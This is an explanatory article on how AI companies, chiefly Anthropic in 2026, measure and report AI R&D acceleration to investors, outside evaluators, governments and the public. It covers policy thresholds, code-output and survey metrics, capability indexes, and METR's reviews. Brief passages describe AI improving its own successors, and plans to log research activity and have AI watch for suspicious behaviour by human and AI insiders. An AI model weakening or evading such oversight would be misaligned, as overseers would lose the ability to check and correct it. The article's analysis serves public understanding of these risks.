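# Why AI companies report R&amp;D acceleration differently to investors and to safety reviewers

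## AI research acceleration and the people it is reported to

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results in the research that leads to the next models. AI research and development (R&D) acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve because of this help, compared with a stated baseline. Companies describe it in share prospectuses, safety reports, the documents they publish with new models and private briefings to outside evaluators. Their figures and wording vary between these channels, and the readers of each have different decisions to make.

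Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to address several of these readers at once in the autumn of 2026. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an account of the filing by the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the company reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.618 billion for the first half of the year and an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules. SEC rules require a company that publishes an adjusted profit in such a filing to show how it was calculated from the standard figure. A week after filing, Anthropic added in its first amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings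 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Nobody has set a standard measure of AI progress, so Anthropic had no standard figure from which to derive that statement.

### Four accounting terms

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the standard US rules for financial statements. They define what counts as revenue or cost and when a company must record it, so that operating losses at different companies are roughly comparable.

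Adjusted earnings, also called pro forma or non-GAAP earnings, are profits that a company recalculates by its own method, usually leaving out costs that managers consider unrepresentative. Anthropic's adjusted results leave out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, according to the investor research site Sacra.

A reconciliation is a table that lists, line by line, the differences between the company's own figure and the standard one. For Anthropic's first half, the lines must add up to the $2.311 billion difference between the loss and the adjusted profit. An investor who thinks pay in shares is a real cost can subtract it from the adjusted profit.

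Assurance is an independent professional's stated conclusion on whether a report is reliable. In reasonable assurance, the level used for financial audits, the accountant gives a positive opinion that the statements are fair. In limited assurance, the accountant does less work and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. A prospectus can also contain numbers with no audit opinion. Rijo points out that Anthropic's interim statements for 2026 are unaudited.

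### Faster researchers and faster progress

Productivity uplift is how much more a person or team gets done, or how much faster they work, with AI. It is usually much larger than acceleration, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose an engineer's project takes five days of writing code and analysing results and five days of waiting for a training run on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the coding and analysis five times as fast, that part takes one day and the whole project takes six. The engineer can report a fivefold speedup on the work AI helps with, while projects finish only about 1.7 times as fast. The rate at which the models themselves improve may rise by even less, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs, which require more chips.

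Anthropic's safety policy earlier referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could be misread as doubling researchers' productivity. The company revised the wording in April 2026 to rule out that reading.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The policy in question is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8. In it Anthropic sets capability thresholds and the safeguards it plans for each. The threshold for automated R&D can be met in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which applies under these conditions:

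- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, that is, two years of baseline progress in one year.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
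- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The pace must be double both baselines, so the faster baseline sets the threshold, which makes the test harder to meet. The standard for attribution is much looser, since Anthropic need only find it plausible that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and does not have to show that this is true or even likely.

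The word "expect" matters most for anyone trying to check the result. The case for including it, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is that by the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind the models tested is already over, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision too late. But outsiders can examine an observed trend, and they can't examine a forecast that the company keeps to itself. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models. As Zinner notes, it did not tell them which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

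The arithmetic of doubling is also less obvious than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows 3× and algorithms become 3× as efficient, for a combined "effective scaleup" of 9×. Gains of this kind multiply, so two such years make 9 × 9, or 81×, and a company that doubles its rate of progress has to achieve the 81× in one year. If compute still grows by only 3×, better algorithms must supply the other 27×. At the old pace that would take three years, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. (Earlier versions of the policy had a much steeper baseline, the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that at about 35× a year, which made a doubling roughly 1,000×.)

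Research labour must speed up by more than the algorithmic progress it produces. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much more in a personal capacity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments. In the simplest economic model with this assumption, output grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress needs a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold, but calls it very uncertain.

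The 9× labour speed-up assumes equal weights. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, a threefold gain in algorithms would require a labour speed-up of about 4.8×. On either assumption, a company could truthfully report that AI had made its researchers three times as productive and still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

### What crossing it sets off

The measures Anthropic lists for the threshold are safeguards and disclosures, and do not include a pause in training. The company plans "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It intends to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It will test its models systematically for signs of bad goals, and it wants its internal testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outside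 participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It will then report on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

A separate set of recommendations for the whole industry is more demanding than these plans. They include security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and a strong argument that the developer's models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

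The threshold also changes what outsiders are entitled to see. The policy calls a model that crosses it "highly capable." If a risk report covers such a model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions, Anthropic must put the report through a full external review. But the label applies to individual models, while acceleration is a trend across models, so a finding about future models leaves it unclear which existing model, if any, the label now applies to.

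### The counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version has a category called AI Self-improvement with two levels. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, meaning it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

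The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both companies have revised these frameworks before, so the wording depends on the version.

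A company whose models improve at twice the baseline rate, largely because of AI, has probably crossed Anthropic's threshold. It is far below OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speedup, but may have passed High long ago, since High is effectively a level of productivity uplift. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the answer depends on what "substantially" means, which the company decides for itself. Three developers with identical research records could therefore honestly give three different answers about whether they had reached their acceleration threshold.

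### Who receives which document

| Audience | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Registration statement (S-1), including the prospectus, and its amendments | Whether to buy the shares, and at what price |
| Outside evaluators | Risk report with few or no redactions, sometimes with internal data and briefings | Whether the company's account of its risks is sound |
| Governments | Filings under AI safety laws | Whether to investigate, enforce or legislate |
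| The public | System cards, redacted risk reports, interviews and announcements | Whether to trust and use the models, and what rules to demand |

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from investors when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The cover of the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator, including the SEC, has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Acceleration bears on the value of the shares both as a business plan and as a risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", where AI improves AI, as the company's core business plan. Huxiu found the same process, recursive self-improvement, in the prospectus's list of AI risks.

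Outside evaluators see more of the evidence but have less formal power. A risk report is a company's periodic account of the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. In a full external review under its policy, Anthropic sends reviewers a version redacted only on legal grounds and asks them for public comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report freely but may not reveal confidential material. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, still decide whether to go ahead with a model. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, so they can notice if the public version misleads.

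Governments receive documents written to legal definitions, which may differ from a company's own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its policy, and uses separate compliance documents to address the statutory definition in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Under that law, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These models matter most for acceleration because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to it.

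The public depends mostly on system cards and redacted risk reports. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and safety findings. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated R&D than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

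## How the choice of measure changes the reported acceleration

A company can measure AI's contribution to its research in several ways. It can count the code that AI writes or the output of each engineer, ask its staff how much faster they work, or track how quickly its models' test scores rise and estimate how much of the rise AI caused. Counts and polls are easy to carry out and tend to give large numbers. Test scores come closer to measuring acceleration itself, but they require more data and judgement, and the numbers are usually smaller. Anthropic's figures for 2026 cover nearly the whole range.

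### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The share shows how much of the code Claude writes, but not whether engineers get more done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines, its share is 80% and output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds another 400, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as high.

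The share also cannot exceed 100%. If the engineer keeps writing 100 lines while Claude's part grows from 400 to 900, total output doubles but the share rises only from 80% to 90%. Another doubling of output raises the share to 95%. A company whose output is still growing fast can therefore report a share that hardly changes.

### Code output per engineer

In the same article, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The article's introduction gives the same eightfold increase but uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. Output per engineer was already climbing in 2025, so the two comparisons should give different multiples.

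What could an eightfold gain in coding mean for research? Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, AI makes it eight times as fast, and nothing else changes. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.5 for everything else and 0.5/8 for the coding, so the overall speed-up is:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1 / 0.5625 ≈ 1.8

However fast the coding becomes, the speed-up cannot reach 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

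This calculation assumes that each project needs the same mix of code and other work as before. The amount of code would then also rise only 1.8-fold, but Anthropic counted eight times as much. If the extra lines are worth as much as the old ones, researchers must now be using code for work they used to do in other ways. For example, they might run many versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

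Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, allows for this and gets a higher answer. Kwa (2026) uses the same kind of economic model as Cotra, in which research output is the amount of code to the power 0.5 times the amount of other work to the power 0.5. The exponents are the shares of time that each took before AI. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

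Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other research work, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The answer barely changed:

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
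| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move their time to other tasks, and AI must make coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times the code in the little coding time left. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller gain is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when output is about eight times the old level, which is a mathematical coincidence.

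The weak point of this measure is that a line of code from 2026 may not be worth as much as a line from 2024. One of Kwa's three reasons for doubt is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa then adjusts for AI probably speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, and gets a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times.

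Researchers may also have AI write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Researchers may also write more code than is good for the research because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa still thinks coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI was already writing most of the code when this increase began, so the wordiness of AI-written code can't explain much of it. The model also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

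Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which estimate is right, because that depends on what the code does.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The number of commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer was 5.1 times its December 2025 level, according to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum. This figure isn't comparable with the eightfold one, because a commit can be of any length and engineers were already using AI heavily in December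 2025.

Unlike the earlier article, the study has a comparison group of 74 engineers who did not adopt agents. Code output rose sharply among the 192 who did. Colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote, which is some evidence against a fall in quality. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to adopt agents, as the study acknowledges, and those with the most to gain may have started first. The company also concedes that more code does not mean better code or better business results, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

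The same study's figure for agent hours is even larger. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. Agent hours measure how much AI labour is used, not what it produces. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

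### What staff say about their own speed

Polls avoid the problem of valuing a line of code, because people can judge their work as a whole. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the low-value extras that worry Kwa. Anthropic said it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

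By the autumn, staff using Anthropic's internal models were informally reporting a much higher speed-up of about 12×, according to Cotra. Cotra had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a tenfold labour speed-up, and points out how well the two numbers match. The match is weak support for either number, because the estimate is rough and nobody checked the staff's answers against their work.

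These results also don't show a tripling between March and autumn, because the staff had different models and an informal report isn't comparable to a poll with a fixed question. Even within one poll, the choice of average matters. For an earlier model, Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median speed-up of 2× and a mean of more than 3×, according to a thread quoted by wunan, a LessWrong forum user. A few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

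METR has long been sceptical of such surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

The best-known part of that research is the 2025 trial that Kwa used to estimate wordiness. METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. The AI tools of February to June 2025 made the developers about 20% slower, but the developers believed they had been about 20% faster.

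The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The misjudgement is still relevant, although Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which matters little at Anthropic. If people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, their estimates of a fourfold or twelvefold gain need support from other evidence.

METR began a second trial of developer productivity in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems it ran into. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And some participants ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task meant little.

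Developers also withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR therefore considers its estimate from the second trial a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. As the benefit of AI grew, the people who benefited most dropped out of the experiment. Companies are left with polls and output counts, which probably overstate the acceleration, while the randomised evidence understates it.

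### The slope of a capability index

A researcher's speed is only an input to model progress. To see whether models are improving faster, a company needs a measure of capability that it can track over several years. Individual benchmarks are useful for too short a time, because early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later models reach the maximum score.

A capability index merges many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

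expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known results. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a web page about the organisation. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable. Acceleration is the number of index points gained per year now divided by the number gained per year in the baseline period.

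METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most thorough estimate of that ratio. METR had unusual access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main results appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.
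- Under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4.

METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only scatter in the data under one method of analysis. The choice of method adds more uncertainty, and the lowest estimates from METR's alternative methods show hardly any acceleration.

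The drop to 1.4 is harder to interpret, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own trend the better guide. Because these explanations support different numbers, a company could defend either 1.9 or 1.4 as its headline figure.

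### Choosing the baseline period

METR's baseline starts in March 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly all of METR's baseline therefore covers a period when progress was already fast.

If Anthropic's models had followed Epoch's trend, a pace 1.9 times the 2024–25 rate would be 3.6 times the 2022–24 rate (1.9 × 1.9). Both figures would be true, but the larger one would sound far more alarming or impressive. It would also be a misleading measure of AI's help with research, since a new training method probably explains much of the first 1.9-fold increase. METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

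The start date chosen for the fast period has an even larger effect when there are few models. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted its index trend with breaks at different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The slope after the later break depended almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6.

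### Counting unreleased models

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The extra data points from unreleased models also change the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that capability took a single step up with Mythos and then kept rising at the old rate. The unreleased models came after that step and kept gaining quickly, which counts against a step alone. This matters for forecasts because a single step puts a company a fixed few months ahead of its old schedule, while a steeper slope keeps increasing its lead.

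In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture also fits the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A company that described its progress this way would report an acceleration of 1.6 plus a one-off gain. Outsiders can't test a model they have no access to, so they have to rely on the company for the data behind all of these versions.

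### How hard the tasks are

A ratio of slopes is meaningful only if a point gained at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point gained at the top. The clearest evidence that this condition isn't always met comes from another measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Anthropic reports that the horizon of leading models now doubles about every four months, down from seven, an acceleration of 1.75 times.

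Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

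Anthropic's own examples show how much the choice of measure could matter. It lists task lengths of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Task length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second, so judged by these three models alone, progress slowed. But much of the first year's gain came in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder, so a scale based on difficulty could show progress speeding up.

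Tests hard enough to measure the newest models are also running out. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks long enough that models fail some of them, and early in 2026 METR described even its expanded set as nearly saturated. It found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's internal benchmarks have the same problem. Once models get nearly everything right on most tests, the recent slope depends on the few hard tests that remain.

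Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, because those are easy to mark. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can affect its own index. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks for this reason, and calls the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. A company that reported the same number without the words "on well-specified tasks" would be making a much stronger claim.

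### How much of the slope to credit to AI

A steeper slope can have causes other than AI. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in the year to October 2026, according to Tencent Technology's account of the employment study, and more researchers should produce more research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

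Turning 80% into a speed-up requires one more choice, and the simplest is to add the contributions. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have produced a pace of 1.72. The other causes account for the remaining 0.18.

But causes of growth often multiply. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast and better management makes it 1.2 times as fast, the combined result is 1.8, not the 1.7 that adding would give. To assign AI 80% of a multiplied total of 1.9, one takes 80% of the total's logarithm, which is the same as raising 1.9 to the power 0.8. AI then contributes a factor of 1.67, and the other causes contribute a factor of 1.14.

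One could also compare the actual pace with the pace without AI. In the additive version, the other causes alone would have brought the pace to 1.18, so the company is moving 1.9/1.18, or about 1.61, times as fast as it would without AI. "AI's contribution" could therefore be 1.72, 1.67 or 1.61, based on the same measurements and guess of 80%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the 80%. If AI caused only 55% of the acceleration, still a majority, its contribution in the additive version would be about 1.5.

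Anthropic's threshold also depends on the no-AI comparison, because the pace must be double that baseline too. If the other causes would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate on their own, Anthropic would need to reach 2.36 times the old rate. Cotra, who summarises the rule as double the fastest earlier rate, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. METR's central figures do not quite reach 2 or 2.36, though its uncertainty range easily includes both.

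### One laboratory, five true figures

Most of these measures can be derived from one another, given some assumptions. In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived. They still write as many lines as before, AI writes another seven times as many, and every line is equally useful. In a baseline year, the laboratory's compute grew 3× and its algorithms became 3× as efficient, as in Anthropic's example. Its compute is still growing 3× a year.

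To get from faster researchers to faster research, Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the speed of research grows roughly with labour to the power 0.55 when compute is fixed. The laboratory could then report any of the following:

| Measure | Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 87.5% | 7 of every 8 lines |
| Code output per engineer | 8× | 1 + 7 |
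| Speed of each researcher | 2.8× | Square root of 8 |
| Speed of algorithmic research | 1.8× | 2.83 to the power 0.55 |
| Overall rate of AI progress | 1.4× | Algorithms improve 7× a year instead of 3×; with compute, 21× instead of 9×, or 1.4 baseline years in one |

A recruiter might honestly cite the 8× increase in code shipped by Anthropic's engineers, and a safety team might honestly cite the 1.4× figure. Kwa compares the 1.8× figure with Anthropic's threshold, but the 1.4× figure is the better match because the policy now counts growth in compute as part of the baseline. By that measure, Anthropic is well short of a doubling, despite the 8× increase in code.

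Anthropic made a similar pair of statements in 2026. In April, it said in the system card for Mythos Preview that its acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. Within about three months, it reported eight times as much code per engineer. Kwa thinks the statements are probably compatible because they describe different quantities. But Anthropic has not published the method behind the April statement, so nobody outside the company can convert one quantity into the other to check whether they agree.

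## What AI companies have told investors, reviewers and the public

Anthropic's statements are the easiest to compare across audiences. During 2026 the company published two risk reports and a series of system cards, gave METR access to private data, and filed and then amended a prospectus. Much less material is available for Google, and even less for OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

Many of the statements are about different things, such as how much code AI writes, what one model can do, or how fast models improve from one generation to the next. So two statements can sound contradictory and both be true. The most useful comparisons are between two accounts of the same evidence, and both of Anthropic's risk reports allow such a comparison.

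### The February risk report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in AI or other key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models already did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out.

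The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. What readers learned about the answers depended on which account they had:

- In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
- In the system card for Opus 4.6, it disclosed that five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
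- In private correspondence with METR, it said that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR covers all three accounts in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. It wrote that an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it also published an updated review without that complaint, but advises readers to use the original.

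The answer options are a bigger problem than the miscounted answer, because the lowest probability an employee could select was "below 50%". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who saw no chance, and a 40% chance is a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic began the questionnaire by explaining that it would use the responses to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and in the main table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

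METR also objected that full automation was too narrow a test. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously and bring the dangers that worried Anthropic. METR suggested tracking earlier warning signs, such as how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on the inputs to research.

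METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic had also given METR some information from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR found the public summary generally consistent with it. So in the spring, the private evidence METR saw does not seem to have shown a much faster pace than Anthropic described in public.

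Anthropic had some control over whether METR could publish these criticisms. Under a pilot arrangement, it could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not veto or remove anything. For METR's autumn reviews, the agreement let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose when Anthropic had done so.

### Two public messages before the summer

Even the public received mixed messages. In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published the article that put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, the institute wrote that AI had already started to speed up AI development and that this could lead to models building their own successors.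 It argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing development.

A reader would have concluded from the system card alone that a doubling was some way off, but the article alone might have given the impression that AI had nearly taken over the work.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) described the situation as of July 15. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated R&D since the February report. It also addressed how much AI was speeding up progress short of full automation, a question METR had previously found missing.

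The public version gave signs that AI R&D was speeding up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Anthropic also raised its risk estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

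Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic showed METR. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

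METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. (A leading indicator is a measure that should change before the test scores of finished models do.) At that pace, a company makes 23.6 months of baseline progress in a year, compared with the 24 months the threshold requires.

The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true if the 1.97 figure was right. It would also have been true if the figure were 1.2, and readers of the public version could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

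The public wording matched the view of most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic, who, according to Zinner, lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls a crossing by that date plausible, but agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It describes the threshold as an early warning, which a company can cross while the danger is still small.

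Anthropic told its reviewer, METR, that it might have crossed the threshold, but the public version of its report left out this doubt and said the company had not crossed it. METR published its review on November 5, so the public learned of the 1.97 figure about 12 weeks after the report came out.

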